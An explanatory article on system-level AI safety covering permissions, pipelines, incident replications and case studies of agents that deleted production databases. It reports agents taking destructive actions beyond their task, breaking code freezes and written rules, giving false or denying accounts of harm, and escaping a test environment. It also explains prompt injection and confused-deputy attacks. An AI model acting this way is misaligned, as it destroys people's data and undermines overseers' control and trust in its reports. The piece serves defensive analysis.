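# System-level AI safety: how permissions, integrations and business processes turn small model errors into large harms

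## How a wrong output becomes a loss

System-level AI safety deals with what surrounds a trained AI model in use: the software that carries out its outputs, the accounts that software can reach, the business process it serves and the people who might notice a mistake. The subject became pressing when companies began letting language models send payments, edit files and run commands. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page records an April 2026 case in which a coding agent deleted a software company's production database (the hosting provider later recovered it). The agent used an access token that, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave access to everything in the customer's hosting account.

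The same error can be harmless or ruinous, depending on the permissions, integrations and business processes around the model. Much of the risk therefore comes from these parts of the system, and the people who build the system can find and reduce it.

### The parts of a deployed system

A hypothetical mail-order company uses a language model to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. A program passes the message to the model, which requests the order record, reads the price and requests a payment. The money then goes out.

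The *model* is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A model that produces the words "refund $4,000" has only produced text. To issue the refund, it has to write a *tool call*, a structured request to run an operation such as a database query or a payment. The *harness* is the software around the model that carries out its tool calls and may ask a person for approval first. The harness feeds the result of each call back to the model, which can then issue another, sometimes for hundreds of rounds (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). An *agent* is the whole program, in which a model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The US agency NIST describes an agent system similarly in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding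 software" that gives it tools.

The word "harness" has no settled meaning. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses it for the instructions and guardrails a model works under and counts the tools separately, while Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) includes the tools. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, usefully distinguishes the harness from the environment, meaning the files, databases and services the agent acts on. The refund agent's environment includes the order database and the payment service.

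The agent needs a *credential* to reach the payment service. A credential is a key, token or password that lets its holder use a service. A *permission* is any operation that a credential or account allows, whether or not anyone intended its use. The mail-order company issued its key so that the agent could refund the price of a kettle, but the key allows payments of any size, so the agent also has permission to make large payments that nobody at the company had in mind.

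After the payment service, one program books the refund in the accounts and another sends the customer a confirmation. A series of automated steps like this, in which each step takes the previous one's output as its input, is called a *pipeline*. In this company, people come in rather late, when the customer sees the money arrive and when someone goes through the accounts.

### One error, step by step

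The refund agent handles 2,000 requests a day, and the average refund is $40. The order database stores prices in cents, so a $40 order appears as 4000. The model reads this correctly in 99.5% of requests, but in the other 10 a day it reads the cents as dollars and pays $4,000. Each error overpays the customer by $3,960, so the company loses $39,600 a day on top of the $80,000 it owes in refunds.

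The error starts as a number in a piece of text. If a clerk saw that text as a suggestion, they would probably notice that no kettle costs $4,000, and the mistake would waste only a few seconds. Real cases can start with errors just as small. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents (mostly coding assistants) misusing the files they could reach. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde (~). An unescaped tilde also stands for the user's home directory on that system, so the command deleted the home directory.

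The refund agent's harness receives the text, finds a well-formed tool call with an order number and an amount, and runs it. A harness can check more than form, but it has to check the right thing. Many coding harnesses filter commands by matching their wording against a list, and Zhong and colleagues traced 52 of their reports to filters that checked a command's wording but missed what it would do.

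The payment service then checks that the key is valid and allows a payment of this size. Both are true, so the service sends the money. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, states that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" that agents can introduce. The unlimited key is a *hazard*, a condition of the system that leads to harm when combined with an ordinary error. The key was unlimited from the first day, but it caused no loss on days without a misread price, which is why hazards are easy to overlook. The usual remedy is *least privilege*, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs them.

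The effect extends slightly beyond the bank account. The bookkeeping program records a $4,000 refund and the mailer confirms it to the customer, because neither has another source for the amount. If a later step used the refund totals to set a budget, it would also use them without checking.

Someone then has to notice the harm, and the agent may not help. Zhong and colleagues examined 207 reports that involved confirmed damage or a demonstrated attack. Among the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, gave a false account of events in 11%, and acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%. Where the reports showed whether users were aware of the harm, 83% of users noticed it at once. The share is probably lower in general, because these were mostly people at their own computers with the damaged files in front of them, and harm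 that nobody notices seldom becomes a public report. In the refund example, nobody watches the agent's payments as they go out, and a customer who receives $3,960 too much has little reason to report it.

Recovery comes last and depends on what was lost. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 31% were easy to put right, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% could not be fully repaired (23% were total losses and 17% partial). Some effects, such as a leaked password, cannot be undone. An overpaid refund falls in between, because the company can ask for the money back but some customers will have spent it.

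### The loss as a product

These steps combine into a rough piece of accounting:

> loss = volume × error rate × share that passes the safeguards × loss per action × time to discovery − amount recovered

Volume is the number of actions per day, and time to discovery is in days. A *safeguard* is any measure outside the model that prevents, limits or reverses harm. Two kinds directly affect the third factor. A *gate* is an automatic check between two steps of a pipeline, and a *human checkpoint* is a point where an action waits for a person's approval. The refund agent starts with neither, so every error passes and the share is 1.

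| Factor | Refund agent at the start | What mostly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 2,000 requests a day | The business process |
| Error rate | 1 in 200 | The model |
| Share that passes the safeguards | 1 | Gates and human checkpoints |
| Loss per action | $3,960 | Permissions and limits |
| Time to discovery | Open; each day adds $39,600 | Monitoring |
| Amount recovered | $0 | How reversible the action is |

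Because the factors multiply, a tenfold improvement in any of them cuts the loss by the same amount. If nobody notices the overpayments for ten days, the company loses $396,000. A model that made the error once in 2,000 requests would reduce the loss to $39,600, and so would keeping the old model and noticing the overpayments after one day. The company can't retrain the model, which it probably rents from a supplier, but it can check its payments every evening.

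Waiting for the supplier to reduce the error rate may not be enough to limit losses. *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, March 2026) reported research which found that agents' reliability was improving more slowly than their capability. That finding may not apply to models released since then. But if a company gives a more capable agent more work, its losses can grow even while the error rate falls.

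The formula uses averages, so it is a poor guide to rare disasters. For an agent that might delete a database once in all the time it runs, volume times error rate is a tiny number that nobody can estimate well, and the result depends almost entirely on the loss per action. A better measure in such cases is the *blast radius*, the most damage one wrong action could do with the permissions the agent has. The refund agent's typical error costs $3,960, but its blast radius is far larger because the key has no limit and a different misplaced digit could send out as much as the payment account holds.

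### Why the factors do not stay separate

The table attributes the error rate to the model, which is mostly right, but the rate also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model. Liu reports that GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval, a set of coding problems, rose from 48.1% to 95.1% when a program let the same model work in repeated rounds. Liu also describes WildClawBench, a test that keeps the task and files constant and varies only the harness, and the results change with the harness. In the refund agent, the equivalent change would be small. If the order database returned "40.00 USD" instead of "4000", the agent might no longer misread the amount.

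Zhong and colleagues counted the model as a cause in 168 of their 290 reports and the harness in 218, with many reports in both groups. Those counts fit the thesis, but they may overstate the harness's role. When an agent does damage, any guardrail in its way has by definition failed, so the harness will be counted as a cause of many accidents that began with a model's mistake. The team was also arguing for its own safeguard, a file system that can undo an agent's actions. The overlap is the more solid finding, because a failure with two causes can be stopped in two places.

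The system's own factors also affect one another. Human review reduces the share of errors that get through, but it becomes less effective as volume rises. Zhong and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users who face constant permission requests begin to approve everything unread or switch the requests off. A reviewer who catches nine in ten bad refunds at 20 cases a day is unlikely to do so at 2,000. The amount recovered depends on how soon the error is discovered, since money is easier to get back after a few days than after a month. How soon it is discovered depends partly on the model, because a model that has misread 4000 as a dollar amount will most likely report a correctly paid $4,000 refund if someone asks it to summarize the day's work.

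A builder who estimates each factor separately and multiplies them may greatly underestimate the risk. If the gate and the reviewer both take the amount from the model's own summary, they will tend to miss the same errors. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of errors may then together stop little more than 90%, rather than the 99% they would stop if they failed independently.

### Accidents and attacks

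The errors described so far were accidents, but an attacker can also cause them on purpose. The most common method against agents is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent has to process. For example, a customer of the mail-order company could add a fake note from the accounts department below the complaint about the kettle, setting the refund at $4,000.

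Accidents and attacks both cause harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and similar systems. In 92 of them, no adversary triggered the failure, and 87 of those caused harm. Another 110 were attacks or attempted attacks seen in real use, and 92 of those caused harm. Most of the remaining records are vulnerabilities and demonstrations that researchers published before anyone was harmed. The registry can't show how often agents fail, because it doesn't count the agents that ran without trouble. The team's employer also sells security products for agents. Still, the records show that accidents are not a minor category. Kumar and colleagues also checked InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case involves an attacker. A company that tested its refund agent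 only on those cases would not learn whether the agent confuses cents with dollars.

The error rate of 1 in 200 describes ordinary customers' messages, but an attacker looks for wording that works and then sends it again. A hundred successful messages asking for the same $4,000 would cost $396,000 in an afternoon. An attacker can also cause more than the typical loss per action by asking for as much as the key allows. Less of the money will be recovered, too, because someone who meant to take it will have moved it.

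The same permissions, though, cap the damage in either case. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives the example of a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits all of the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The logs in this scenario look legitimate because every action ran under the agent's own identity, so the excess permissions delay discovery as well as increase the loss. Anthropic likewise says that the more tools an agent can use, the more an attacker can do after getting in.

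For the mail-order company, a ceiling on refunds would limit the loss equally well whether the cause was a misread price or a forged note from the accounts department. Checking a random one in fifty refunds would probably catch the cents error within a few days, at 10 errors a day, but an attacker who needs only one very large payment has a 98% chance of avoiding the check.

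## Deciding whether the risk lies in the model or in the system around it

A builder with a limited budget has to divide it between getting a better model and building better protection around the model. The argument for spending most of it on the surroundings goes roughly like this:

1. A model's output does no harm until something acts on it.
2. The amount of harm depends on what acts on it, meaning the permissions, the later steps of the pipeline and the business process.
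3. Every available model sometimes produces wrong outputs, and nobody can list them in advance.
4. A company that deploys a model can change the parts around it but usually can't change the model.
5. Most of the risk therefore lies in the surrounding system, and most of the safety work belongs there.

The premises are mostly sound, but the conclusion is ambiguous. It could be a claim about causes, that the refund agent could not have overpaid anyone without the unlimited payment key. That is true, but the agent would not have overpaid anyone without the misread price either. When a loss is the product of several factors, we cannot assign a percentage of it to any one of them.

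Saying that the risk lies in the system could also mean that, across many deployments, differences in harm come mostly from differences between the systems and only slightly from differences between the models. Whether this is true is an empirical question, and the answer depends on which models and systems are compared.

A builder needs to know whether a day's work on the system prevents more harm than a day's work on the model. Much of the evidence is instead about what causes harm or why it varies, so using it to decide where to put effort takes some care.

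### What accident research contributes

The argument is older than language models. The sociologist Charles Perrow took on a position paper about the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) looks back on that work and describes a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and the damage cascades.

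Perrow held that interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to such accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that operators can't see or can't understand in time, and calls a system tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly changes others. The refund pipeline is tightly coupled because the money leaves as soon as the model requests it and the bookkeeping follows automatically. If the company held all refunds until the evening, the coupling would be looser and someone would have a few hours to notice a $4,000 refund for a kettle.

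By Perrow's standard, though, the overpaid refunds would not be a normal accident. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima as normal accidents because he thinks management failures caused them and complexity and coupling only contributed. The refunds belong with those cases, because nobody thought to limit the payment key. Perrow considered normal accidents unpreventable and wanted society to abandon some systems, but that pessimism hardly applies here, since someone could remove the hazard in an afternoon by limiting the key.

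Dulac and colleagues find Perrow too pessimistic even about complex systems. They say the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra safety devices, which add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues would rather remove hazards and loosen the connections between parts. They also observe that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. The same reasoning applies to AI models, since a limit on payments also covers errors that nobody foresaw.

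Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises only when the parts of a system interact. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability, the probability that it meets its specification over a given time, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it.

Leveson's clearest example is an accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every setting as it was. It did so when a signal indicated low oil in a gearbox. By coincidence, the reactor had just received its catalyst and the cooling water was still running at a low rate. The computer kept it at that rate, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. Every part had worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not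 have helped. Leveson advises working out which constraints the whole system must enforce (in this case, something like "no catalyst without enough cooling") and asking why it failed to enforce them.

She also argues that the owners of the Bhopal plant had cut refrigeration, maintenance and staff for years, so another event would have triggered the leak if one worker's omission had not. Similarly, if the supplier fixed the refund model's confusion of cents and dollars, the model would still have the unlimited key when it made its next error.

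AI developers have been slow to take this up. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied Leveson's lessons to AI and concluded that neither the research literature nor policy proposals had incorporated them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that test scores for robustness, fairness or alignment describe a component, while safety is a property of the whole system. The refund model's 99.5% accuracy is also a component score, and it stays the same whether the key allows $50 or the whole account.

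Unlike a valve, an agent can look for another route when it is blocked, and it chooses its next action in situations that no specification describes. Leveson's theory shows that a good component is not enough for safety, but it doesn't show that the component's quality matters little.

### The dispute over language models

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that safety is not a property of a language model itself, using phishing emails as their main example. A phishing email may look like any other work email, with a deadline and a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the only way a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails is to refuse to write emails at all. They would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

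They limit the claim in several ways. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies "less strongly" to accidents. They exempt material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. They also don't regard alignment and testing as useless.

The argument is weaker for accidents, probably because a phisher hides the context on purpose, while a company wants its agent to have it. The mail-order company can tell the model that its prices are in cents. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the model's ignorance, and in accident cases better information can sometimes fix that.

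*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen O'Keefe, 2024) replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its context, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. O'Keefe and the authors he answers, Narayanan and Kapoor, disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor say only that defences against misuse must "primarily" be outside the model. O'Keefe's position is hard to fault, but it leaves the builder to decide case by case.

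A more serious objection is that the same flaw recurs wherever the model runs. If 1,000 shops like the mail-order company rented the same model and stored their prices in cents, together they would lose $39.6 million a day, and each would have to discover the hazard for itself. One correction by the supplier would help them all. So even if deployers can't change the model and therefore have reason to work on the system, the supplier still has reason to improve the model.

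A capable model may also find a way around the safeguards. The argument that the risk lies in the system assumes that the model's errors stay within fixed limits. An agent determined to finish a task may treat a limit as another obstacle, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The permissions granted to such an agent understate the risk, because the blast radius also includes any further access it can obtain, which depends on the model.

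### Rebuilding the incidents

A proper test of whether the risk lies in the model or in the system around it has to remove one suspected cause and see whether the harm stops. Counting causes in incident reports can't settle the question. Zhong and colleagues counted the harness as a cause more often than the model, but their tally depends on how someone reads each report. Kumar and colleagues start from the view that agent failures are system failures, so their registry can't independently test that view.

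In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with a framework called ROGUE-AI. They used AI agents to collect 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and check each against the most detailed source available. The checks led to corrections in 76 cases and revealed two reports that their own sources contradicted. Other agents then built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents.

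Each replication has an incident version, which contains the hazard identified in the report as the cause, and almost all have a matched control, which lacks only that hazard. An agent works on the same task in both, and a program then inspects the files, accounts and messages to decide whether harm occurred. Wang and colleagues did not rely on the agents' own descriptions of what happened, which can be misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

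One experiment reproduces a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The user asks the agent to repair a broken search function. The project's tests recreate a table in a database that the live site also uses, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes the site's 1,206 records, which are synthetic in the experiment. The five models wiped the records in about half of these sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

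The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two from OpenAI, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-luna. Each normally ran three times in every condition. Over all replications they caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. The rates varied a great deal with the cause:

| Cause of the incident | Replications | Lowest harm rate among the five models | Highest |
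|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted component: a malicious or altered tool | 13 | 49% | 73% |
| Unchecked authority: a high-impact action without the usual limit or approval | 19 | 29% | 44% |
| Goal overreach: the agent leaves the scope of its task | 9 | 21% | 45% |
| Wrong target: the wrong database, recipient, amount or unit | 10 | 17% | 21% |
| Instruction disregard: the agent breaks an explicit rule | 8 | 0% | 30% |
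| Untrusted instruction: mostly prompt injection | 43 | 0% | 28% |

Wang and colleagues calculated that differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between root causes explained 18% and differences between models 2%. The 18% is presumably part of the 75%, since the root cause is a feature of the replication. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39. Wang and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on the environment and the task.

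Most of the real damage also happened without an attacker. Of 199 incidents that qualified for replication, 72 had caused harm in actual use. In 62 of those, nobody attacked the agent, which typically did its task and missed an ordinary hazard, much as the computer at the English reactor followed its instructions. Only two of the 72 were prompt injections. By contrast, 88 of the 89 researchers' demonstrations in the collection involved an adversary. Companies that lose data to an attacker may be less willing to publish than a developer who lost some files, so the true share of attacks could be higher, though it would have to be much higher to make accidents unimportant.

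### How far these results go

The near-zero harm rate in the controls is largely a result of how the team built them. A control was supposed to make the harm impossible whatever the agent did, and the team checked this by running a deliberately reckless program through it. The gap between 18% to 33% with the hazard present and at most 1% in the controls therefore doesn't prove that the hazard matters far more than the model.

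The team also ran a program scripted to act carefully, which had to complete the incident version without causing harm. So either removing the hazard or having the agent choose carefully prevents the harm. Even with the hazard in place, the five models avoided harm in at least two-thirds of their sessions. The comparison with the controls is good evidence that the reports mostly named real causes, but it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from the model and how much from the system.

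The variance figures come closer to doing that, but the 2% comes from comparing five models of roughly one generation. In the main runs, these five current models reproduced the reported harm in only about half of the replications. Older or weaker models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, reproduced 23 incidents that none of the five had, with the replications unchanged. Those 23 count towards the 89% that Wang and colleagues reproduced overall. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions on 63 replications, where the five ranged from 15% to 35%. The share of variance due to models would almost certainly rise if the comparison covered a wider range of models.

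An average over all replications can also hide large differences between models in a single replication. In the Replit replication, GPT-5.6-luna wiped no records in 66 sessions, although the five models together wiped records in about half of their sessions. For a company deploying an agent for one job, the choice of model may therefore determine nearly all of the risk.

The 75% needs similar caution because it covers everything that differs between replications, including the user's task, the product being imitated and how the builder reconstructed it. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the originals, the two versions agreed on whether the incident repeated for only 6 of them. Some of the 75% therefore reflects how the tests were built, so it does not measure the share of risk that comes from permissions.

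One of the incidents that only an older or weaker model reproduced resembles the refund agent's error. An agent sent $441,000 in cryptocurrency after getting the unit wrong. Llama-3.1-8B repeated the mistake, but GPT-5.6-luna didn't make it in any of 60 repeated sessions. This is real progress in the model and evidence against the view that only the system matters. That result isn't enough for a shop with 2,000 requests a day, however, because an agent that errs once in 200 requests has a 74% chance of handling 60 without an error. A test of that size would usually miss a fault that costs the shop $39,600 a day.

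Wang and colleagues also tested whether better information would have prevented the harm. They took the replications in which each model caused harm most often, in 85% to 98% of sessions, and added a note after each tool's output. A note stating the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests would drop the production database, reduced harm to 1 in 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the others. A note that gave only the fact left harm at 58% to 82%, and repeating the rule in the user's message left it at 67% to 80%. Adding a safe way to do the task helped little unless the task description mentioned it.

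These warnings support the idea that many accidents begin with missing context. In practice, they help in fewer cases than the figures suggest, because someone has to know about a hazard before writing a warning about it. A company that knew its tests would delete live data could run them on a separate database, which would protect the live data whichever model the company used.

How well warnings work also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues revisited 208 harmful sessions, stopped each at the first harmful step and let the same model choose again with one thing changed. At least one change removed the harm in 118 sessions, where the most common causes were that the task had asked for the step or that the agent had never seen the hazard. In 42 sessions no change helped, not even a warning immediately before the step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 22 of those, Gemini 3.5 Flash for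 15 and GPT-5.6-luna for none. Because the changes affected only what the model read and not what it was able to do, the 42 sessions are evidence against relying on information but provide little evidence about the value of tighter permissions.

Most of the replications ran in a simple harness that the team wrote, and commercial products might do better. To check, the team ran ten replications of destructive actions in two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions. That is lower than the overall rates, but probably not because of the products, since the same models in the team's own harness caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions on the same replications. All the products' failures came from one hazard, in which the user's files were in cloud storage with only empty placeholders on the disk. The agents copied the placeholders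 and then deleted the originals. The products ran unattended and skipped their approval prompts, so the test covered their built-in instructions and tools without one of their main safeguards.

The experiment provides the least evidence about models that find ways around their limits. Wang and colleagues did recreate the start of the Hugging Face incident, with 70 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Half could not finish their task because a decryption key had supposedly gone to another agent. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stranded agents posted requests there. When the file listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running. In another run, 39 of 50 stranded agents posted even though a rule in the prompt prohibited messages to other agents. That run also included a sentence about scoring that is not in the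 original report and may have added pressure.

The replication shows that a written rule does little to stop agents that have the means to break it. It doesn't show agents breaking through a technical limit, because an offline test could not reproduce the weaknesses that let the real agents escape. The replication therefore leaves the objection about capable models largely untested.

### What the defences achieved

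For the claim about leverage, the most useful results concern defences. Wang and colleagues took these from the incident reports or from the vendors' later fixes. In many cases they also tested an adaptive variant, which aimed at the same harmful result in a form that the defence might not recognise. Pooling the five models gives these totals:

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in the adaptive variants |
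|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, or labels on untrusted text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks at the tools, such as limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking, which follows where data came from and where it may go | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Different defences ran on different replications, so the percentages give only a rough ranking. Instructions did worst, and their results depended on the model because an instruction works only if the model follows it. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced 21 of the 26 failures. Results for the checks at the tools varied less between models, with harm rates between 2% and 5% for every model.

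In the adaptive variants, the rates under tool checks were no longer similar across models, ranging from 10% for GPT-5.6-luna to 43% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The checks that failed matched the form of an action but missed its effect, the same weakness that Zhong and colleagues found in command filters. Once a check has a gap, the outcome depends on the model's choices again. A check holds up better when it is tied to the property that matters for safety. In one replication, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it applied to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description.

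Confirmation had a perfect record because the simulated user approved only actions that were part of the task, and it never got tired or approved a request without reading it. A human reviewer could at best match that record.

Confirmation can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 94 of 234 tasks without a defence (40%) and 7 of 27 with confirmation (26%), probably because it was waiting for approval or because the user refused a step the task needed. It did better with tool checks (57 of 120) and with data-flow tracking (18 of 27). The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without, but the mix of tasks differed, so this doesn't show that confirmation helped them. The amount of work lost seems to depend on the model, so a company would have to measure it for its own agent.

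### A rule for dividing the effort

These results support first limiting what a reckless model could do, then improving the model's choices within those limits. The builder can borrow the reckless program from Wang and colleagues and run it in a copy of the system with fake money and data. If it causes a loss that the company could not bear, a better model is the wrong remedy, since it would only make that loss rarer. A reckless program in place of the refund agent would empty the payment account, so the builder needs to remove the unlimited key before comparing models.

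The harm that remains once limits are in place mostly looks like normal work. For example, no sensible limit would stop a $40 refund to a customer who was never owed one. The choice of model and the information it gets will do more to prevent such errors than another restriction, and it would be worth spending a few days on realistic test cases.

Some systems need more attention to the model from the start. One is an agent that reads messages from strangers, because harm rates from untrusted instructions ranged from 0% to 28% across the five models. Another is a system whose output does harm as soon as someone reads it, such as a medical advice chatbot, because there may be no tool call to block. A supplier whose model runs in thousands of companies should also put a far larger share of its effort into the model than any one customer would.

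If the agent can run commands or search for credentials, the builder should also test the limits with the model that will operate within them, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes that model. Wang and colleagues spent between $0.54 and $47 to rerun the full set of replications on one model.

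## Reading past failures: from the first error to the damage

A builder deciding which limits to set can learn a lot from past accidents. News reports usually mention the agent and the damage, such as a missing database, but skip the steps in between, where safeguards should have stopped the error. To fill this gap, the builder can record six things about an incident: the first error, the permission it used, each safeguard that was missing or failed, the effect, how someone noticed, and what they recovered. The builder can then ask which single change would have stopped the harm.

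Any one of several changes would usually have prevented the loss, because it depended on several conditions at once. The most valuable change is one that would also have prevented harm from a different error made with the same permission, which correcting the first error rarely does.

Each entry needs a source beside it, because accounts of these accidents mostly come from people with a product or reputation to protect and often contradict each other about the safeguards.

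### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X on 25 April 2026, a little over 30 hours after the deletion. He did not yet know whether three months of data would be recovered. Railway, the company that hosted the database, had restored everything by the time Abdelwahab wrote its account.

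On Friday 24 April, the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a coding agent, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent hit a credential mismatch and, by Crane's account, decided on its own to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. Abdelwahab agrees that nobody had told it to delete anything.

When Crane later asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed only the test environment would be affected. That fits the facts, but a model can write a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it is true. The command itself is better evidence, and Crane and Abdelwahab both published the same command.

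To carry out the deletion, the agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. It also worked for everything else in the account, including deleting live volumes, which Crane says he did not know. The two accounts differ about several of the safeguards that should have come next:

| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
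|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token has full authority, and nobody can limit it by operation, environment or resource | Customers could limit tokens to a workspace, a project or an environment, but the setup steps did not make the choice obvious |
| Deletion | One request deleted the volume at once, with no confirmation | The same, although the dashboard would have delayed the deletion by 48 hours |
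| Backups | They were on the same volume and disappeared with it | Railway also kept offsite copies, but the deletion made the backups look unavailable |

Crane overstated his case about the token, since narrower ones existed, but they might not have prevented the deletion. Apart from a scheme for outside apps, the levels that Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. Web domains normally belong to the live site, so a token limited to the live project could probably still have deleted the live database. The existence of narrower tokens therefore doesn't undermine Crane's demand for tokens that customers can limit by operation.

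The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers who had no accounts in the restored database. Crane expected fixing that mismatch alone to take weeks.

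Crane noticed the loss quickly and alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that the data came back on the Sunday, and that Crane and Cooper both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. The 30 hours in Crane's post cover only the period before it was written, so the recent data was missing for longer. Most of that time was spent finding out whether a copy existed and reaching someone who could restore it.

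PocketOS may also have been lucky that the agent deleted a whole volume. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for the same rescue after a database command had wiped a live database. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because Railway keeps snapshots for volume deletions like the one at PocketOS. The other customer's command had emptied the database but left the volume in place.

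Several changes could each have prevented all or most of the harm. Correcting the mismatched credential would have prevented this accident but few others. Removing the token from the file would have closed one route, though the agent might have found another. If the token had only allowed changes to domains, the deletion request would have failed, whatever the agent believed about the volume. A delay before permanent deletion, which Railway has since added, would have let Crane undo the damage himself.

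Only Railway could offer the last two. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its database with another provider. This would not have stopped the deletion, but it would have reduced the lost bookings from three months' worth to perhaps a day's. Crane's post ends with five demands, all addressed to vendors, so readers can easily miss that his own company could also have limited the damage.

A better model would not obviously have helped. Crane points out that he was paying for the most expensive tier and had written explicit safety rules into the project. In its explanation, the agent quoted an order never to guess, which it wrote that it had broken, and a rule against destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks versions of code. The git rule did not literally cover deleting a disk, but the order not to guess did apply. Crane concludes that such rules are advisory and that the services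 an agent calls have to enforce limits.

### Three other deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after its queries came back empty, and it described itself as having "panicked". That description deserves the same caution as the PocketOS confession, but an empty query result is an ordinary event in development.

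The error became destructive because Replit at the time used the same database for preview, testing and live use, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports. SaaStr admits it had never considered that possibility. The other safeguard, a code freeze, existed only as an instruction, which Lemkin had repeated eleven times in capitals. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that the agent broke another freeze two days after the deletion, seconds after Lemkin had posted that nobody could enforce one.

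Lemkin apparently found the data missing when he returned to the project. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, although he lost around 100 hours of working time, according to heise online. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account. Anyone recovering from an accident like this should check the backups directly and ignore what the agent reports about them.

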